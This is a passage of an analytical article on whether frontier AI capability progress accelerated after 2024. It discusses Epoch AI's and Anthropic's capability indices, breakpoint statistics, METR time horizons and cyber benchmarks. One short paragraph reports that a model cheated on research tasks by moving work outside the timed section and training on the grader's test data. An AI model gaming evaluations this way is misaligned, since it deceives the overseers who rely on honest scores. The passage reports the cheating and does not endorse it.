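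The real record also has far fewer useful data points. A new model took the lead about once every three months between late 2021 and late 2025, so two or three months after a real acceleration the test might have only one new frontier model to use. Claude Mythos appeared to be ahead of the trend on Anthropic's index, but Todd argues in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that a single uncertain data point hardly changes the best estimate of a trend. He also notes that Anthropic had been behind on the ECI, so one strong model could be the company catching up, or the result of an unusually large training run that it could not keep repeating.

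### The break in 2024

On the real scores, the procedure placed a break in April 2024, although the chart's caption says March. The frontier rose by 0.352 units a year before the break and 0.689 after it, or about 8 and 16 ECI points a year. The ratio of the slopes is 1.95, just under the threshold of 2, so the test did not formally flag an acceleration. The threshold would also miss the ratio of 1.9 that METR found for Anthropic's own index, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Falling just short of 2 means little in either case, because the threshold is a convention and the estimates are uncertain by far more than 0.1. When Ho and colleagues added the sparse data from before 2023, the ratio fell to about 1.7 and the break moved to mid-2024.

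Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* repeated the analysis with the ECI. It covered 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, 17 of which were at the frontier when they came out. Epoch AI tested 5,000 possible dates for the change and chose 8 April 2024. The frontier rose by 8.3 points per year before that date and 15.5 points per year after it, or 1.85 times as fast. Epoch AI rounds this to a 90% acceleration in the page's introduction.

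Epoch AI estimated the uncertainty by resampling the data with replacement and refitting the lines to the frontier of each sample.

| Quantity | Best estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Slope before the break (points a year) | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
| Slope after the break (points a year) | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Slope ratio | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Date of the break | 8 April 2024 | 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 |

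Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch AI compared them using the AIC and BIC, which penalise extra parameters. Lower values are better. The AIC was 43.6 for two lines and 48.8 for one, and the BIC was 47.0 for two lines and 50.4 for one. Two lines had the lower AIC in 90% of the random samples and the lower BIC in about 80%. This favours a break, though not overwhelmingly. Both measures count the breakpoint as one ordinary parameter, which probably understates how much freedom a search over 5,000 dates gives the fit.

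Only six of the 17 frontier models predate the break, so the estimate of the old rate depends on very little data. The six scores also don't lie close to a line. The frontier rose from 104.0 (DeepMind's Gopher) to 118.6 (OpenAI's GPT-3.5) in the first 14 weeks of the record, then took almost two years to gain another 8 points and reach 126.6 with Claude 3 Opus. The slope of 8.3 points a year averages these two periods. The scores for the oldest models are also very uncertain. Megatron-Turing NLG, an early 2022 model from Microsoft and Nvidia, has an interval from 94 to 127. Epoch AI advises caution about estimates for pre-2023 models but says that excluding them does not substantially change its conclusions.

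The newer rate is better established and has lasted. In the September 2026 edition of the ECI, the frontier rose by about 14 points a year between o1 (December 2024) and GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026), in line with Epoch AI's recent trend estimates. If 2024 had brought only a one-time jump, the later rate would have stayed at around 8 points a year.

### Reasoning models and time horizons

The usual explanation for the faster progress is that developers began training models to reason at length before answering. Every model that advanced the frontier in Ho and colleagues' data after October 2024 was a reasoning model. A forecast made at the start of September 2024 from the earlier trend would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress.

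OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024, five months after the estimated break and about three weeks after the end of the break's 90% interval. The method could explain part of this gap. If the first reasoning models were a step above their predecessors, fitting two lines that meet would start the steeper slope before the step. In the hypothetical jump between years 2 and 3, for example, the best breakpoint is at about year 1.7 once the year 4 reading is included. But some of the rise did come before reasoning models. In the data behind Epoch AI's analysis, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 132.3 in May 2024, five points above the April version of GPT-4 Turbo.

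Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) allowed for a jump in level and a change of slope at the same time. It compared eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. It fitted each curve to the data up to a certain point and predicted later releases, then added one more data point and repeated the process. The main measure was the error over the next six months. This is a stricter test than fitting all the data at once, because a flexible curve does not predict better by fitting past noise.

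The analysts applied the curves to the ECI, METR's 50% time horizon, an index of maths benchmarks and an index based on WeirdML. On the first three, the best predictions came from separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast, so the data show both a jump and an acceleration. But this split benefits from hindsight, since nobody could have fitted a line to reasoning models before they existed. Several other accelerating curves also predicted well, so Epoch AI says it cannot determine a precise growth rate.

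A record that gives each release equal weight can appear to accelerate if developers release models more often. Epoch AI therefore repeated the comparison with only the main numbered releases from three companies, and with daily values filled in between releases. The broad conclusions stayed the same.

A break in METR's time horizons supports the same explanation, but estimates of its size differ. Epoch AI found a 40% acceleration in October 2024. Ho and colleagues cite METR's finding that the doubling time may have fallen from seven months to four, which would make growth 1.75 times as fast. *METR time horizons now 10x year* uses METR's 2026 update, which added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, and estimates growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. The ratio of these growth rates is ln 10 / ln 3, or 2.1. The post forecasts that growth will slow again in 2026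 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a large share of developers' computing budgets.

### A possible measurement artefact

The two breaks may not be independent evidence. Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that both could come from a change in the tests. Many new benchmarks in maths, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared around the time of the ECI's break, and these are the skills reasoning models are best at.

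Suppose models improve at a constant 20 points a year at reasoning and 10 points a year at everything else. An index that gives reasoning a weight of 25% will rise by 12.5 points a year. If new benchmarks raise that weight to 75%, the index will rise by 17.5 points a year. The slope ratio is 1.4, although no skill is improving faster.

Lewis ran Epoch AI's public code and found that benchmarks from 2024 onwards had slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as older ones. Without the penalty on large parameter values, they were about twice as steep. He would expect this if the index had tilted towards the skills of reasoning models, but he acknowledges other explanations. The newer benchmarks may simply be steeper, in which case the formula corrects for it. Most of the test results also come from recent models, so benchmarks that are much too easy or too hard for these models may appear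 less steep than they are.

METR's mix of tasks could also make steady progress look like an acceleration when a model moves from short tasks to longer ones. The shortest tasks, about a quarter of the total, come from a set of brief software actions, and most of the rest come from a set of longer tasks. Lewis finds that the models' overall success rate starts to climb faster at about 25%, roughly where the longer tasks begin. A longer task is like a chain of short ones. If a model's success rate on each short step rises from 90% to 95%, its chance of completing ten steps in a row rises from 35% to 60%.

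WeirdML is the only one of the four measures on which Epoch AI found no acceleration, as a single straight line predicted its results best. Lewis sees it as a rough control because it is one benchmark with a shallow slope, so neither a changing mix of benchmarks nor a steeper second set of tasks could change its trend. Epoch AI suggests instead that WeirdML shows no acceleration because developers have not trained models for its test conditions, which allow five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI also has only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so its analysis could easily have missed a change in the trend.

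The objection weakens the case for a general acceleration more than the case for one in maths and programming. METR gives every model the same tasks, so a changing mix of benchmarks cannot explain the break in its trend. If the acceleration were an artefact, it would have to have arisen in two different ways at about the same time. But the three measures that accelerated consist largely of programming and maths, where a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check.

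Refitting the ECI with only the benchmarks from before 2024 would test the objection, but many of those benchmarks can no longer separate the best models. Lewis did not attempt this kind of refit because he expected the sparse data to hide any trend. Running older models on the newer benchmarks would also help, because it would show how fast AI was improving on those benchmarks before 2024, provided the older models did not all score near zero.

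### Sequential tests

Ho and colleagues call their method ad hoc and suggest borrowing from sequential testing, a branch of statistics for data that arrive over time. The main benefit would be control over false alarms. If an analyst checks the index every month, and the checks are independent with a 5% chance of a false alarm each, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 - 0.95^12, or 46%. Real checks share most of their data, so the chance is lower, but still well above 5%.

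A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is a standard method for repeated checks. Suppose the index normally rises by 3.5 points a quarter, with independent random variation (standard deviation 3 points), and the analyst wants to detect a doubling to 7 points. Each quarter, the analyst subtracts 5.25, the midpoint between the two rates, from the observed rise and adds the result to a running total. If the total falls below zero, it is reset to zero. The analyst raises an alarm when the total exceeds a limit chosen in advance.

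While progress is steady, the total loses 1.75 points in a typical quarter and stays near zero. After the rate of progress doubles, the total gains 1.75 points a quarter. By a standard approximation, a limit of 5.4 points produces one false alarm every ten years on average and detects a doubling after about 11 months. A limit of 2 points shortens the delay to under six months but produces a false alarm every two years. The analyst can choose the limit before seeing the data, and critics can check that choice.

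One very large quarterly gain could also push this total over the limit, so the analyst would have to check the following quarters to tell a jump from an acceleration. The total would start to fall again after a jump but keep rising after an acceleration. Refitting can also change the gap between two older models by almost a full quarter's normal progress, as it did with o3 and GPT-5. A fair trial of any sequential test would therefore have to use the values that Epoch AI had published at each date, without later revisions.

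## What the indices showed for the strongest models of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic ran the two-line test on its own models. It had just trained Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release. Its safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, required it to judge whether AI systems were speeding up AI research so much that two years of progress would fit into one. The model's *System Card* (2026) introduced the Anthropic ECI (AECI) as a first check. If the index showed no acceleration, Anthropic could be fairly sure that AI was not causing one; otherwise, it would have to look for the cause. The check can miss a speed-up from AI if something else, such as the growth in computing power, slows down at the same time.

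### How Anthropic built its index

AECI uses the same item response formula as the ECI. Anthropic started from Epoch AI's code and combined its own scores with Epoch AI's in one table. The table covers about 300 models, most of them from the public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to Anthropic. Each setting of a model, such as with or without chain-of-thought, counts as a separate model.

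Only a few models and benchmarks connect the public and internal halves of this table. Errors in the linking scores can shift or stretch one half relative to the other, as in the example with benchmarks E and H, so Anthropic warns against comparing AECI values with public ECI values.

A poor link distorts the slope ratio less, because the ratio compares Claude models with one another. If the link turned every Claude model's true capability C into u + vC, both slopes would be multiplied by v and their ratio would stay the same. Errors that affect new Claude models differently from old ones could still distort the ratio. Such errors could arise if Anthropic's staff tended to write benchmarks for skills they were also training into the newest models.

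### The slope ratio at three breakpoints

For each model, Anthropic kept only the setting with the highest AECI, and dropped every model that did not score higher than all earlier ones. It then placed the break at each of the three models before Mythos Preview in turn. The slope ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3. The table shows the slopes for the two extremes, in AECI points a year.

| Breakpoint | Rate before | Rate after | Slope ratio |
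|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

Mythos Preview is the only frontier model after Opus 4.6, so the rate of 67.4 is little more than its gain divided by the two months between the announcements. If Anthropic had announced the same model two months later, the rate would have been about half as high and the slope ratio close to 2, but the model's lead over the old trend would have shrunk by only about 2.5 points. The lead is therefore a steadier measure of a single new model than the slope ratio is.

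Dropping the models that set no record adds a bias to the slope ratio. Suppose one model sets a record and the next five fall short of it. Progress has stalled, but the ratio does not change until another model sets a record.

### The error bars

To estimate the uncertainty, Anthropic refitted the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, and reported the range that contained 95% of the results. It called Mythos Preview's error bars "quite large" because few benchmarks were hard enough to place the model precisely. The interval for its successor, Mythos 5, was about 4 points on either side. A 4-point error in Mythos Preview's value, spread over two months, would change the later rate by 24 points a year and the ratio at the last breakpoint by about 1.5.

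The true uncertainty is probably larger, because random subsets of the same benchmarks overlap heavily. Suppose that AECI were a plain average of n benchmark results, each with variance s². Another set of n benchmarks would then produce an average that varies with variance s²/n. The average of a random 80% of the existing benchmarks varies around the full average with only

(s²/n) × (0.2 / 0.8),

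or a quarter of that variance, which is half the standard deviation. To show how far the value might move with a different set of benchmarks, the interval would have to be about twice as wide. AECI isn't a plain average, so this is a rough guide. Comparisons between two Claude models are more precise than their separate intervals suggest, because both models took many of the same tests and share some of the error.

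Anthropic named the choice of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty, because another reasonable selection could give more or less weight to Mythos Preview's strengths. To test this, it refitted the index after removing families of benchmarks and groups of models. It described the slope ratio as relatively stable, but wrote in its conclusions on AI research that the size of the bend "varies significantly" with the data and the method. The existence of a bend therefore seems better supported than any estimate of its size.

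Anthropic also checked whether every new model looks like a break from the trend when it is new. For each earlier release date, it refitted the whole index with only the data available then. This is the right way to test a method that relies on the newest point, which is always the least certain. However, Anthropic's account of the check gives no slope ratios for those dates, so outsiders can't compare Mythos Preview's departure from the trend with earlier false alarms.

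The scores also need checking before anyone fits an index to them. On a separate set of AI research tasks, Mythos Preview cheated in two ways Anthropic had not seen there before. In one task it moved the work outside the timed part of the program, and in another it found the grader's test data and trained on it. Anthropic excluded the invalid runs and had people check the best scores. It also found that a bug had limited models to a fifth of their normal working memory, and retested Opus 4.6.

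### Eight months of progress in two

Anthropic's chart suggests that the company made about six months of progress in two. Opus 4.6 is at about 153 on the chart and Mythos Preview at about 161, and a gain of 8 points takes about six months at the earlier rate of 15.7 points a year. Some commentators concluded that the progress was worth more than eight months, because they multiplied the two months by 4.3, the ratio of the new rate to the earlier one. The new rate of 67.4 points a year would have produced a gain of 11 points in two months, so the fitted line seems to exaggerate the step between the two models.

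Nine days after the announcement, Anthropic published a simpler comparison in its system card for Claude Opus 4.7. It fitted one straight line to its eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6. The line rose 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, or about five months ahead. Anthropic had therefore made about seven months of progress in the two months since Opus 4.6. The result still depends on the release date. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of the model on 24 February, and counting from that day would raise the lead to about 7.4 points.

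Opus 4.7 was only about 1 point above the line, which is within the margin of error. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, thezvi inferred that Mythos Preview led because it was larger, and that the gap between the two models roughly measures how much the extra size added. If so, the lead was a one-time jump that Anthropic could repeat only by building an even larger model. But two models released nine days apart are weak evidence of whether Mythos Preview would speed up Anthropic's later work.

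Another objection is that the jump was large for Anthropic but unremarkable for the industry. Todd's suggestion that Anthropic was catching up fits the public scores. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.7* reports an ECI of 156 for Opus 4.6 and 160 for a March 2026 model from OpenAI. If AECI and ECI points are about the same size, half of the 8-point gain only closed that gap.

Others tried to place Mythos Preview on the public scale, where it has no general value. The technology writer Ramez Naam used Claude Opus for the conversion and got a less impressive result than Anthropic's. But his value for the older Claude 3 Opus didn't match the public one, which casts some doubt on the conversion. A better comparison became possible in June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the general-access counterpart of Mythos 5. Fable 5 has a public ECI of 162.5. A line starting at GPT-5 and rising 14 points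 a year reaches about 162 by June, so Fable 5 is on the public trend.

These findings are compatible because a company that was behind can jump above its own trend and only reach the trend of other companies. Anthropic was asking whether its own research had sped up, so the comparison with its own trend is the relevant one.

Time horizons could not settle the matter either. Todd notes that METR's results correlate fairly well with AECI, perhaps because AECI includes many agentic coding tasks. If the time horizon doubles with every 5 points on AECI, an 8-point gain would triple Opus 4.6's horizon of about 12 hours to about 36 hours. Commentators who instead used 8.6 months of progress and a three-month doubling time got 87 hours. METR could not check either estimate because its tasks did not give reliable measurements above 16 hours.

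Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects to such conversions altogether, arguing that horizons extrapolated from ECI scores greatly overstate the length of the research tasks that AI can do in practice. He cites OpenAI's internal data, in which the length of real tasks completed at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. His criticism is of what people infer from the index, and doesn't bear on whether Mythos Preview was above the earlier trend.

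### Why Anthropic did not attribute the bend to AI

Anthropic accepted that its progress had sped up but gave four reasons for not reading this as a doubling caused by AI. The most direct was that it could trace the gains to particular advances by human researchers. It interviewed them, and they confirmed that the AI models of the time had given them no significant help. Anthropic admitted that this was the reason it could support least in public, because the details were commercially sensitive, but it gave more of them to outside reviewers.

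It also pointed out that the slope is a lagging measure. Any help AI gave in building Mythos Preview came from earlier models, and Mythos Preview's own effect on research would appear only in its successors. This is a sound point, but it also means that the index can confirm an AI-driven acceleration only after it has begun.

The third argument concerned productivity. In a survey, Anthropic's technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI (the geometric mean of widely varying answers). Anthropic argued that the pace of research rises by much less, because researchers also need computing power to test ideas at scale. Its best estimate of the overall speed-up was less than twofold, and it thought that doubling the pace would require a productivity gain about ten times larger.

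Suppose a productivity gain of u multiplies the pace of progress by u^e, where e is the share of the gain that carries over on a logarithmic scale. If u has to reach about 40 for the pace to double, then 40^e = 2 and e is about 0.19. A fourfold gain then speeds up progress by 4^0.19, or 1.3 times. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimated that a fourfold gain would speed up progress about 1.75 times, which implies an e of about 0.4. The pace would then double with a productivity gain of only 5.6. The dispute is therefore mostly about e, which nobody has measured well. The fourfold figure is also weak, because it came from an informal poll on the company's chat system, in which employees chose from fixed options.

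Anthropic followed up several early claims that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. The contributions were real but smaller than they first seemed. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person specified. Anthropic noted that it only examined positive claims, so it could have overlooked contributions that nobody reported.

Of the four arguments, the interviews give the most direct evidence of what caused the bend. The other three are reasons an AI-driven doubling was unlikely at that point, and they would become weaker as the models improved.

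### Later Claude models

If Mythos Preview had started a period of faster progress, later models should have moved further and further above the old line. The table extends that line at 13.6 points a year. Its first two AECI values are approximate readings from Anthropic's chart.

| Model | Announced | AECI | Old trend | Points above the trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 153 | 153 | 0 |
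| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 161 | 155 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 156.5 | 155.5 | 1 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 161.3 | 157.5 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 162.1 | 159 | 3 |

The lead shrank from about 6 points to about 3 in three and a half months, which is consistent with a jump followed by slower progress. If the index had kept rising by 28.8 points a year after Mythos Preview, it would have reached about 169 by late July, above the top of Opus 5's interval (158.0 to 167.3). The comparison is rough because Anthropic refits the index for every new model and adds benchmarks. Anthropic reports that the resulting shifts are well within the error bars, but a 3-point change could also fall within them.

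Opus 4.8, released in late May, was on the old trend, and Anthropic (2026) concluded that it did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview. Anthropic described Opus 5 as the first Opus model above the trend and as statistically indistinguishable from Mythos 5. The company did not see this as a further change in slope, though it called the evidence inconclusive. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi likewise took the result to mean that Opus 5 was the first Opus model to reach the level of the Mythos models.

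Models with the same index value could have different strengths. On Anthropic's AI research tasks, Opus 5 made a piece of low-level code run at 449 times its original speed, compared with 431 times for Mythos 5. But the compiler Opus 5 wrote passed 81% of the complex tests, compared with 85% for Mythos 5's.

Opus 5 did not change the published slope ratio. Its index value was nominally the highest so far, but Anthropic did not count it as advancing the frontier. A straight line from Opus 4.5 to Opus 5 would rise by about 18 points a year, only 1.2 to 1.3 times the earlier rate. Leaving such models out kept the ratio at the level set by Mythos Preview in April.

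The estimates rose in the autumn. According to thezvi, Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in its system card for Opus 5.5 and at about 1.7 in the card for a new version of Haiku, its small model. METR's November estimate of 1.9 is almost the same as the 1.86 that Anthropic calculated in April from the breakpoint at Opus 4.5. But the April figure relied on one model, whereas METR had a year of data, including data on unreleased models.

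Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times. It attributed most of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research, but thought that other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. This is consistent with Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview, because human advances could have produced the jump in spring and AI could have kept progress fast afterwards.

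Much of the supporting evidence is secret, however. METR wrote a report of about 100 pages, but before publication Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative. METR also acknowledged that its interviews were hard to interpret. For now, the public has to rely on METR's judgement about the cause and estimate the size from an index that includes unpublished benchmarks and unreleased models.

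### The public index

The public ECI stayed close to its trend throughout. Epoch AI estimates this trend at 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length. The next table compares record-setting models with a line that starts at GPT-5 and rises by 14 points a year.

| Model | Release | ECI | Expected from the trend | Difference |
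|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 150 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 158 | about 0.5 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 160 | about 1.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 162 | about 1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 | 165 | about 1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 | 168 | about 6 |

The frontier rose 15 points a year from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, or 16 if Astra is given the other value Epoch AI has published for it, 167. No model up to Astra was more than about six weeks ahead of the trend line. These differences are too small to be meaningful, because the intervals for the 2026 models are 5 to 7 points wide.

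Claude Fable 5.2 is about 6 points, or five months, ahead of the trend, a lead close to the one Mythos Preview had on AECI in April. It is also 10 points above Claude Fable 5.1, which Lee put at 164 two months earlier. At the usual rate, a 10-point gain takes more than eight months.

Part of that gain may come from Epoch AI's switch to the Bayesian method in the same autumn, because near-perfect scores now count for more and are most common among the newest models. A rough comparison suggests the effect is small at lower scores. OpenAI's March model has 160 on a recent Epoch AI page, while GPT-5.4 Pro, from the same month, had 158.6 in the September data. The effect could be larger for a model with many near-perfect scores. Separating the method's effect from the rest of the gain would require comparing Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 in the same edition of the index.

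Another OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, ranks with Fable 5.2 at the top of the index. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a test of these two and four other models on real work from Epoch AI. None of them met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the model with a five-month lead on the index.

Models at the top of the rankings do not stay there long. According to Epoch AI, Opus 4.7 ranked third of 176 models when it came out in April and later ranked 30th of 240.

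### A leap in cybersecurity

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because of its gain in cybersecurity, a field that the general index barely covers. CyberGym tests whether a model can reproduce known security flaws in 1,507 tasks based on real open-source software. Mythos Preview succeeded on 83% of them and Opus 4.6 on 67%. Mythos Preview also solved all 35 of the Cybench hacking challenges that Anthropic ran, on every attempt, so that benchmark can't measure how much better it is.

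The result was more dramatic on Firefox, where the model was given 50 groups of crashes from an old version of the browser and had to turn one of them into a working attack. Opus 4.6 had managed this only twice in several hundred earlier attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded very reliably. Almost every success relied on the same two flaws, whichever group of crashes the model started from. An index that used the results question by question would count 250 such runs as 250 separate pieces of evidence, although most of them show the same thing.

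Even within cybersecurity, the gains were uneven. Outside testers found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than 10 hours. It failed on another simulation, of industrial control systems, and found no new way to escape a properly configured sandbox.

Epoch AI's cyber version of the index can show a leap like this, but Mythos Preview has no value on the general index for comparison. A leap in security skills would barely change a model's general value. If one of 59 equally weighted benchmarks tested security, scoring 30 points above the trend on that benchmark alone would raise the general value by about half a point.

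Anthropic's later tests show much faster progress in one field than the general figure does. ExploitBench covers 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. It awards up to 16 flags as a model progresses from triggering a crash to running arbitrary code on the target machine.

| Model | Average flags (of 16) | Complete exploits | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 10.80 | 132 | 161.3 |
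| Claude Opus 5 | 10.14 | 99 | 162.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.56 | 2 | On the old trend, about 157 |

The odds of capturing a flag, calculated from average flags, rose a little more than threefold between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, which is plausible for models about 5 points apart on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI. The odds of a complete exploit rose about 65-fold, assuming 410 attempts per model (five for each flaw in each of two test conditions). Five points of general capability would explain that increase only if the benchmark were four times as steep as ARC-AGI. The index would therefore show a far bigger leap if it used complete exploits instead of flags, even though both measures come from the same runs of the same models.

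Anthropic did not deliberately train Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks and attributes its gains there to general improvement. If that is right, the gains are evidence for a deep world, in which one ability improves performance in fields that developers did not target. But Mythos 5 produced a third more full exploits than Opus 5 despite a slightly lower AECI, so the general value doesn't determine skill in this field. The gap widened with Mythos 5.1, which according to Anthropic substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all of the company's cyber tests, even though Fable 5.1, the general-access model in the same release, scored only about 1.5 points above Fable 5 on the public index.
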